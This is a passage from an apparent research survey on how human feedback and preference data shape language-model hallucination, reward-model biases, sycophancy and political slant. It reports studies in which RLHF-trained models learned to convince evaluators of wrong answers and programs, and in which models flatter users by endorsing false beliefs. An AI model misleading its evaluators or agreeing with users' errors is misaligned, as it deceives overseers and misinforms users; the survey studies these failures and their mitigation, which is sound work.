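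Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness, based on the known answers and the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Model size was the same, so the difference came from the more accurate reward. This supports the broader claim that feedback quality matters, although the reward checked only the final result, not whether the reasoning was sound. On the reading task, the model's arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

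The experiment is limited because both models were small, the reading task forced the model to choose an answer, and the evaluators were under time pressure. Another limit is that in the programming task the model learned to satisfy a simulation of human checking, although real people later misjudged its programs.

### When averaging stops helping

Some rater errors cancel out and others don't. Suppose that several people score the accuracy of an answer on a numerical scale. Each score equals the true value plus a shared bias b plus an individual error, which averages zero and has a variance of σ². If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' individual errors, the expected squared error of the average of n scores is

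b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula follows from adding up the errors. The variance of the average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². This gives [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n², which simplifies to the second part of the formula. The bias is the same for everyone, so it adds b² however many people take part.

If raters share a bias of b = 0.5, and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of σ = 1 and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.2, the average of five ratings has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.61. With 100 raters, the error is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.458, so using twenty times as many raters reduces it by about a quarter. Adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.45. If training halved the shared bias to 0.25, five raters would have an error of 0.4225, which is below the limit for any number of untrained raters.

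More raters help most when people disagree at random. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) measured agreement among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test for finding errors in summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any factual error and 0.19 on "intrinsic" errors, which distort information from the source. Averaging more judgements could make these labels much more stable.

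Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because assertive wording can lead all of them to miss the same error.

Adding raters can make yes-or-no judgements worse, because a larger panel deciding by majority is more likely to approve an answer that fools more than half of all raters. In Wen and colleagues' first setting, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. If every wrong answer had the same chance of fooling each evaluator, independently of the others, a majority of five would have accepted 33% before RLHF and 77% after. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the figures for five evaluators are only illustrative.

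Shared working conditions could also make raters' errors correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that raters who work for the same vendor, under the same pressure and with the same distressing material, may drift in the same direction. They illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The variance of the average is then 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times as large as for independent raters, so the 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

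By the same calculation, doubling each of the five groups to 400 people would raise the effective number only from 48 to 49. Dividing the original 1,000 into 50 unconnected groups of 20 would raise it to about 345. If the correlation is real, a developer gains more by spreading the work among separate groups than by enlarging the existing ones.

Spreading the work would not remove a bias that every group shares. In another of their examples, raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The overall preference shifts by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, however many raters there are. If raters would otherwise choose each of two answers half the time, they now choose the favoured one 53% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores that answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about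 0.12.

Reinforcement learning can magnify such a gap. In the ideal case, the odds that the assistant gives the favoured answer rise by a factor of

e^(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Nobody has measured the correlation between RLHF raters' errors, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their numbers as illustrations. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they expect a bias towards emotionally validating replies, not factual errors. To test the idea, they propose an audit that would look for preferences that drift during a work session or after exposure to disturbing material. Some of these checks need records that only the developers and their vendors have.

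### More preferences or better ones

Wen and colleagues' two reward models for reading allow a rough comparison of how the number of ratings matters. The general one was trained on 4.5 times as many human judgements as the task-specific one, yet RLHF raised false positives by almost the same amount, 23.5 points compared with 24.1. This is not a controlled test of quantity, because the two sets also differed in subject and in what people judged. The task-specific raters had unlimited time, but that didn't prevent the problem either. They had judged arguments written by humans or GPT-4, whereas RLHF pushed the model towards new arguments that the reward model overrated.

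*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on the content of preference data. The researchers studied length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to increase that feature while changing as little else as possible. Reward models and other language models then chose between the two versions, and the researchers compared the models' choices with the majority view of three people.

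The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% of the time on lists. Vagueness matters for hallucination because vague claims are harder to prove wrong, and rewarding them more reduces a model's incentive to make claims that users can check.

Four of the models were trained on the same collection of preferences, which includes a data set called HelpSteer2. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models can turn such modest patterns into strong ones. Across the rewritten pairs, the reward models favoured these features on average (correlation of +0.36), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12).

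Surface biases of this kind can arise because a shortcut is easy to learn and works often enough in the training data, so they are not simply copies of what raters want. More data with the same pattern would teach the same shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added artificial pairs in which the answer with more of the unwanted feature was marked as worse. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and cut the gap between how often models and people preferred the altered answers from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

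This improvement came from pairs that separated two things that were mixed together in the original data, and it didn't require a larger model or more raters. About a third of the judgements still conflicted with the human majority. Agreeing with that majority is a limited goal when the majority overlooks factual errors.

### Reward models that penalise doubt

Surface biases can reward hallucination directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models with questions about mathematics and general knowledge. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. A good reward model should do the opposite, because the hedge at least warns the user.

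The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. Training an assistant on these scores would therefore reward it for not expressing uncertainty. Two reward models from the same training process, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, both had the bias against hedged answers, so greater size did not remove it.

Attempts to correct a bias can create the opposite one. An older reward model favoured long solutions to school mathematics problems. Developers selected the data for newer models to prevent this, but several of those models penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

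Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging without collecting any new ratings. They averaged a reward model's internal states separately for hedged and direct answers, and treated the difference as a direction representing doubt. They then removed that direction from the internal states before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer direct answers to questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers to the others. The method also reduced the length bias, but it worked poorly on more complicated biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

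### Conditions under which raters do better

Human feedback has made models more accurate in some respects. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who are generally critical of RLHF, accept that it has reduced hallucination without eliminating it. The adapted models in the *Nature* study answered more questions correctly than the base models. Many requests have no reference answer to check against, so someone has to judge the responses. Using a language model as the rater costs about a tenth as much, according to work that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite, but the model can hallucinate too.

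Careful people can find many of the errors that hurried ones miss. When the models had no style instruction, the researchers who checked Hosking and colleagues' texts reported nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while the evaluators who got many of these questions wrong had three minutes each. Neither comparison separates the effect of expertise from the effects of time and motivation, but both suggest that a developer with a fixed budget might do better to buy fewer but more careful judgements.

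Selecting and training evaluators is not enough to ensure that they catch a model's errors. Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators and dropped those who did poorly, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. The remaining evaluators were still worse at spotting errors after the model was trained with RLHF.

Tools could help raters check more. The program that passed only 26.8% of the full tests looked correct because its evaluator had written only a few simple tests. Software that generated harder ones could have revealed its errors. Researchers have also proposed dividing a task into smaller parts, having a model criticise the answer, and having models debate each other. Wen and colleagues caution that such methods have rarely been tested on errors that are both subtle and misleading, the kind that RLHF made more common in their experiment.

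Developers can also ask raters to mark which sentences are false, which an overall preference doesn't show. Li and Ng found that this kind of precision helped in an experiment with automated sentence scores. The order of the questions also matters. When crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study checked for particular errors before giving an overall score, the score reflected those errors more strongly. Checking first would not help them notice a falsehood they had missed, but it could give the falsehoods they do notice more weight in training.

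## Agreement with the user

Raters can reward a false answer because it agrees with the person who asked, even when they could easily spot the error. If they do this often enough, models learn sycophancy from their ratings. An older finding links sycophancy to model size instead. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user favoured. The questions covered opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, and each began with a user describing their background and beliefs.

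A year later, Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. They found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion parameters or more were sycophantic and became more so with size. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that fine-tuning on instructions raised sycophancy further. Wei and colleagues reduced models' agreement with users' opinions on language tasks by fine-tuning them further on synthetic (artificially produced) examples.

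Such examples can work by making the user's opinion useless for predicting the correct answer. Suppose each example contains a statement and a user's view of it, and the user is right half the time. A model that copies the user then gets half of the training answers wrong, while one that answers based on the statement itself can get them all right. This method doesn't require a larger model or more raters, but the model must already be able to classify the statements correctly as true or false. Otherwise the examples train it on unfamiliar facts, with the risks described earlier.

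### Model size and wrong suggestions

Many newer studies use factual questions, where the right answer does not depend on what the user thinks. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 short questions, alone and with a correct or a wrong suggestion from the user. Larger models gave up fewer correct answers after a wrong suggestion, and in most model families they accepted more correct suggestions. But size had no consistent effect on how often a model corrected its initial error when the user's suggestion was also wrong.

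Wrong suggestions affected models of every size. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" think, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) explains why size can help. A model changes its answer only if the user's pressure outweighs the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. The lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. A model that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, while one that gives them 95% and 5% has a lead of 2.9. If a user's claim reduces both leads by 2, the first model changes its answer and the second does not.

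De Marez and colleagues tested 56 models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters on questions they could already answer. The models' vulnerability to pressure from the user depended mainly on size. The correct answer's lead grew with size in base models and grew faster in instruction-tuned ones, which also became less sensitive to pressure as size increased. Instruction tuning usually made large models more robust but could make small ones less so. However, Yao and colleagues found that size added little to the lead in base models of up to 72 billion parameters.

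Simple objections can produce the opposite pattern. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Larger models often gave in more, and Qwen3 32B did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. An objection without an argument tests compliance more than knowledge, and a very small model may fail to comply.

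A weak model can also seem independent because it can't justify the wrong answer. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-3.5 followed no wrong hints on hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.1 followed them on 8% of those problems. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24–32% of the time.

Two smaller comparisons found no simple relationship between model size and sycophancy. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), size did not clearly predict sycophancy among 13 models playing agreeable characters. *SyPS* (2026) reports that models of similar size differed widely in their sensitivity to social cues.

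Among commercial models, agreement with the user varies a lot by developer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user presses a false or doubtful claim, and tested 14 models on them. The table gives the share of replies that agreed with the claim when they should have corrected or qualified it, averaged over three levels of the user's openness to feedback.

| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
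|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 28% | GPT-4o Mini: 41% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 48% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 2.8% | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 0.5% |

The larger model did better in only one of the three pairs. The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is far wider than any gap within a pair, so training choices probably matter more here than size.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found less sycophancy in models with higher scores on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend in sycophancy by release date since 2024, and every model tested gave more considerations for the user's position than against it.

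Rankings also depend on the kind of agreement a test measures. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of explicit agreement with factual claims, but the least sycophantic of the same models on a test of how far they protect a user's self-image.

### Before and after preference training

If human preferences were the main source of sycophancy, it should increase sharply when a developer starts training on them. Researchers can check this because a few developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training.

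Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on three sycophancy benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning alone, the models' scores were at least 92% of what they were after preference training. One of the largest later increases came when OLMo 3 was trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, which involve no preferences. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points.

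These results don't clear human raters completely. Larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training themselves.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. Base models already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But the three base models that gave usable replies mostly kept their answer when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, this happened most after fine-tuning and less after preference training, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

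This distinction explains part of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. Perez and colleagues measured agreement with an opinion stated in the question, and pretraining can produce that kind of agreement. Studies in which the user objects after the model has answered measure a behavior that post-training mostly adds.

Blank and colleagues found that the share of correct answers OLMo 3 abandoned rose from 12% to 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues measured a much smaller rise, from 60.5% to 63.8%, but they used different questions and a series of increasingly elaborate objections.

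Human raters did not choose the better answers in the main parts of OLMo 3's preference data. In nearly half of it, a fixed rule marked the answer from Qwen3 32B as better than the one from Qwen3 0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. A search found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model never wrongly accepted the correction.

When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs labelled by the fixed rule, the model abandoned 35% of its correct answers. When they reversed the labels but kept the same requests, answers and number of pairs, it abandoned 0.6%. They repeated the training with 15 pairs of answer-writing models and found that the trained model became more sycophantic when the preferred model was more sycophantic relative to the rejected one. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, probably because the signal was spread thinly across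 the data set.

### How a slight preference grows

A preference for agreement can be weak in the ratings and still have a strong effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions for this. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. If answers y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), the probability that a rater prefers y is

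1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a larger difference gives a more lopsided choice.

In the ideal case, reinforcement learning then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of optimization and equals 1/λ, where λ is the penalty in the earlier example about rater strain.

Now take a request that reveals a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let p be the original probability of endorsement. For small β, the change in p is approximately

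β × Cov(A, r) = β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

The covariance, Cov(A, r), is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher rewards. Since β and p(1 − p) are positive, the direction of the change depends only on the difference between the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Weak optimization increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have the higher mean (the mean-gap condition). For stronger optimization, the exact formula replaces r with e^(βr), so a few answers with extremely high rewards can determine the outcome.

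The numbers in this example are invented. A user believes a false claim, and the model can either agree or correct the user. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and it agrees 41% of the time afterward.

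| Raters choosing the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +0.20 | 20% | 41% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 20% | 8.4% |

As the second row shows, bias in the ratings has less effect on a model that knows the claim is false. Such a model almost never agrees with the claim to begin with, so the same bias has little to amplify.

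Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average reward gap between agreement and correction is not positive. Suppose there is one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. Raters choose agreement 60% of the time over nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, an excellent correction. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons on average. But the average reward gap is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, because the excellent correction outweighs the other nine. Weak optimization therefore makes agreement less likely.

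Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.20 removes the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size gives the model closest to ordinary RLHF among models in which agreement does not rise. The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy already present, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to recognise that the user is wrong. They did not test the full method in training.

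They tested whether real reward models have such gaps. For each question with a wrong suggestion from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction did on the rest. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

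### Separating deserved agreement from sycophancy

The theory concerns agreement with false beliefs, but many users are right, so a simple count of agreements can mislead. Suppose 100 users each make a claim, and 80 of the claims are valid. Model A agrees with all 80 valid claims and 5 invalid ones, for a total of 85. Model B agrees with 60 valid claims and 15 invalid ones, for a total of 75. Model A would seem more sycophantic by this count, even though Model B agreed with three times as many invalid claims and did not agree with 20 valid ones.

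The same problem affects preference data, because raters who favour agreement with accurate claims are rewarding accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore applied their validity labels to three preference data sets and had a language model score how far each answer endorsed the user's claims. In a test on 299 answers, the method's classification of answers as sycophantic or not matched the human majority 92% of the time.

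The table shows how often the preferred answer in each data set was more or less agreeable than the alternative. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena records its users' votes. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers.

| Data set | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
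| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Part of the difference comes from ties, since answers in Community Alignment were more often equally agreeable. Among pairs without ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The datasets therefore still differ, but by less than the gaps suggest.

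Much of the preference for agreement was justified. On valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The data sets differed sharply on invalid claims about morals and relationships. Chatbot Arena users tended to prefer answers that endorsed these claims, with a gap of +23.4 points. The gap was only +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that did not endorse them.

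Counting only inappropriate agreement gives much smaller overall gaps: +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery.

But a small gap can matter after amplification. In HH-RLHF, when only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, people preferred it about 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.32, which would multiply the odds of such an answer by almost five when β = 5. For Community Alignment, the same calculation increases the odds by only about 8%. These estimates are rough because they treat all requests alike and assume that the reward model learns the preference exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three data sets.

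Meta produced both this study and the data set that did best in it, Community Alignment. Three of the researchers, Milli, Sheynin and Nickel, also worked on that data set, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. This overlap is a reason for caution, although the graders were models from Google and Anthropic. With two other graders, Community Alignment still had the smallest gap, at +1.5 and +3.4 points.

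A more serious reservation is that, in the study's figures for invalid factual claims, the answers that raters in the United States preferred in Community Alignment were more agreeable by 10.1 points. This rests on only about 125 choices, but it suggests that the data set does not discourage agreement with every kind of false claim.

### Automated rubrics and user profiles

Some developers replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make such a model favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that emphasized it and once with a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

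Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the first kind of rubric and 36.93% with the second, a gap of 2.95 points. Emphasizing the values added only about 2 points to the 37.89% measured with a neutral judge. The first kind of rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than the second for all 20 values, but randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. Automated judges can therefore introduce sycophancy without any bias in human ratings, though the effect in this test was modest.

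Information about the user had a larger effect. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across the 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the match with the user caused the increase, not the additional text. Placing a long conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the message reduced the effect.

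Model size, training data and human ratings stayed the same in this comparison. A model's training determines how sensitive it is to a user profile, but an application can trigger sycophancy just by supplying one. The profiles here were synthetic and unusually explicit, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they did not want to be challenged, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who invited criticism.

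Instructions can also reduce sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were often sycophantic with an ordinary prompt. Prompting them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but also made seven of them cold towards users significantly more often.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic, and published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training.

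On that explanation, the problem was how OpenAI used the signals, not a shortage of them. In the two-answer example, doubling the weight of the reward (an effective β of 10) raises agreement after training from 41% to 65%, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected this. But OpenAI's explanation covers a single update without a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

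### Collection method and number of ratings

How developers collect preferences explains more of the evidence on sycophancy than how many they collect. In the clearest case, the experiment with reversed labels, sycophancy almost disappeared although the number of pairs stayed the same. A fixed rule determined the labels, so the result is evidence about preference data in general, not human raters in particular.

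Adding ratings does not remove a shared preference for agreement, just as it does not remove other errors that raters share. The human data sets also suggest that the collection method matters, but this evidence is weaker because they differ in several ways at once. Zhang and colleagues recruited raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country, whereas anybody could vote on Chatbot Arena. Zhang and colleagues also asked a model to write four answers reflecting different values, instead of drawing four independent answers that might all be alike. In their tests of everyday requests, this raised the share of sets of answers with at least one expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%. Similarly, raters can't prefer a frank correction if all the candidate answers agree with the user.

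Sycophancy may also depend on whether raters wrote the requests themselves. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own messages will reward agreement more, because they share the beliefs the messages express, and so expect less sycophancy if someone else does the rating. The large gap for mistaken moral views in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own messages, fits this idea, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested it. A developer could easily test it by having both the writer of each request and an independent rater judge the same pair of answers.

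## Political and social bias from training text and from raters

A model can also have a slant that stays the same whatever the user believes. This slant may come from the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples or the raters' preferences, and a developer who wants to change it needs to know which.

Measuring a slant requires a baseline, and choosing one is often a value judgement. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about invented people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt left the gender open, every stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. The model chose women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict, except in heavily male-dominated occupations.

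Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in some occupation and a model makes half of its characters in that occupation female. The model overrepresents women by 20 percentage points relative to the workforce but has no skew relative to an even split. Measurements of political slant also depend on the baseline. Researchers can measure whether a model's answers are to the left of US public opinion, but US public opinion isn't necessarily neutral.

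### Partisan text in pretraining

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) changed the training text directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They took two small, now dated models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued pretraining copies of each on six text collections of similar size. These were a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection from news sites, and the same three from the forum Reddit. They first removed potentially hateful text, so any effect should come from ordinary partisan writing.

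Researchers trained language models further on partisan text and measured the effect with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. The models' scores generally moved toward the political leaning of the text. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes. Critics of the test object to its vague statements and unclear scoring.

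The second part of the experiment depends less on that test. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each RoBERTa version to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples and settings. The table shows how well four of the versions detected hate speech against different groups.

| Text used in further pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
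| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were one or two points better at detecting hate speech against the two minority groups, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. There is no clear pattern for hate speech against men, since one right-leaning model did best and the other did worst.

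The models trained on left-leaning text were also stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with misinformation from left-leaning ones such as CNN, while the other models showed the reverse. Partisan text therefore affected factual judgements as well as opinions. Combining the partisan models raised accuracy on misinformation from 88.6% for the best single model to 90.9%. The models made different mistakes, so some cancelled out, as independent errors do among human raters.

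### Opinions before and after human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the US public on 1,498 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Some were base models, and others had been through training with human feedback. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the share of people who chose each one. Their measure is

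alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of answers, ordered for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all". W is the smallest average number of steps needed to turn one distribution into the other. If half of a group chooses the first of four answers, half chooses the second, and the model always chooses the first, half of its probability has to move one step. W is then 0.5, and alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

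The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

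The base model matched moderates and people with low incomes best, while the later model matched liberals and people with high incomes best. But the later model was further than the base model from every group in the table, including liberals. Its opinions had become less varied, and it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, whereas people within any group disagree. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%.

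The groups that text-davinci-003 matched best resemble the young, college-educated workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model. Santurkar and colleagues caution that they can't establish a causal link, because OpenAI did not publish the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Other evidence suggests that raters were not the whole explanation. Almost none of the reported raters were 65 or older, but the base models and the feedback-trained models both matched that age group poorly. A model from AI21 Labs remained similar to the base models after training with human feedback.

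The study did not vary the number of raters, but more raters from the same pool would not correct a slant that they share.

### Tracing a slant to a training stage

More recent studies can examine the training data directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from six data sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. In the four pretraining corpora, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. The ratio was 6.3 in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and 4.5 in its preference data, although political documents made up a smaller share of both than of the pretraining corpora. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

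The researchers then compared the positions in the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model, 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. They conclude that pretraining had already established the match between data and model.

That is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence about causes. The positions expressed in the pretraining corpora are so similar (the average correlation between them is 0.96) that a model would probably match even a corpus it had never trained on. The partisan-text experiment is better evidence that text can cause a slant because it changed the training text, though it used much smaller models.

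Ceron and colleagues use the term "stances" rather than "bias" and do not recommend equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text. They argue that giving every opinion equal space could mean including defences of Nazism.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about opinions on countries. They gave seven base models and their chat versions short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked who had acted less justifiably, then discarded scenarios in which the answers were inconsistent. They scored each country by the logarithm of the odds that the model favours it.

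Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China before post-training, which was not significantly different from neutral, and +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. During post-training, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it.

The pattern across developers is less certain than the result for Qwen. If each direction were equally likely, seven models would split at least this unevenly 12.5% of the time. One of the three Chinese models only moved from a clearly anti-China score to near neutral, and its supposed base version may already have been trained on instructions. The French base model Mistral gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its score means little. A base model may also have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

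Comparing a base model with its chat version shows only that something in post-training changed the answers. It can't separate the raters' influence from that of the fine-tuning text or automated feedback, so it doesn't justify blaming humans, as the title does.

A better way to compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to fine-tune several base models on each of several datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes such an experiment on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. Fine-tuning had only a limited effect, and models with the same pretraining had similar biases even after fine-tuning on different instructions.

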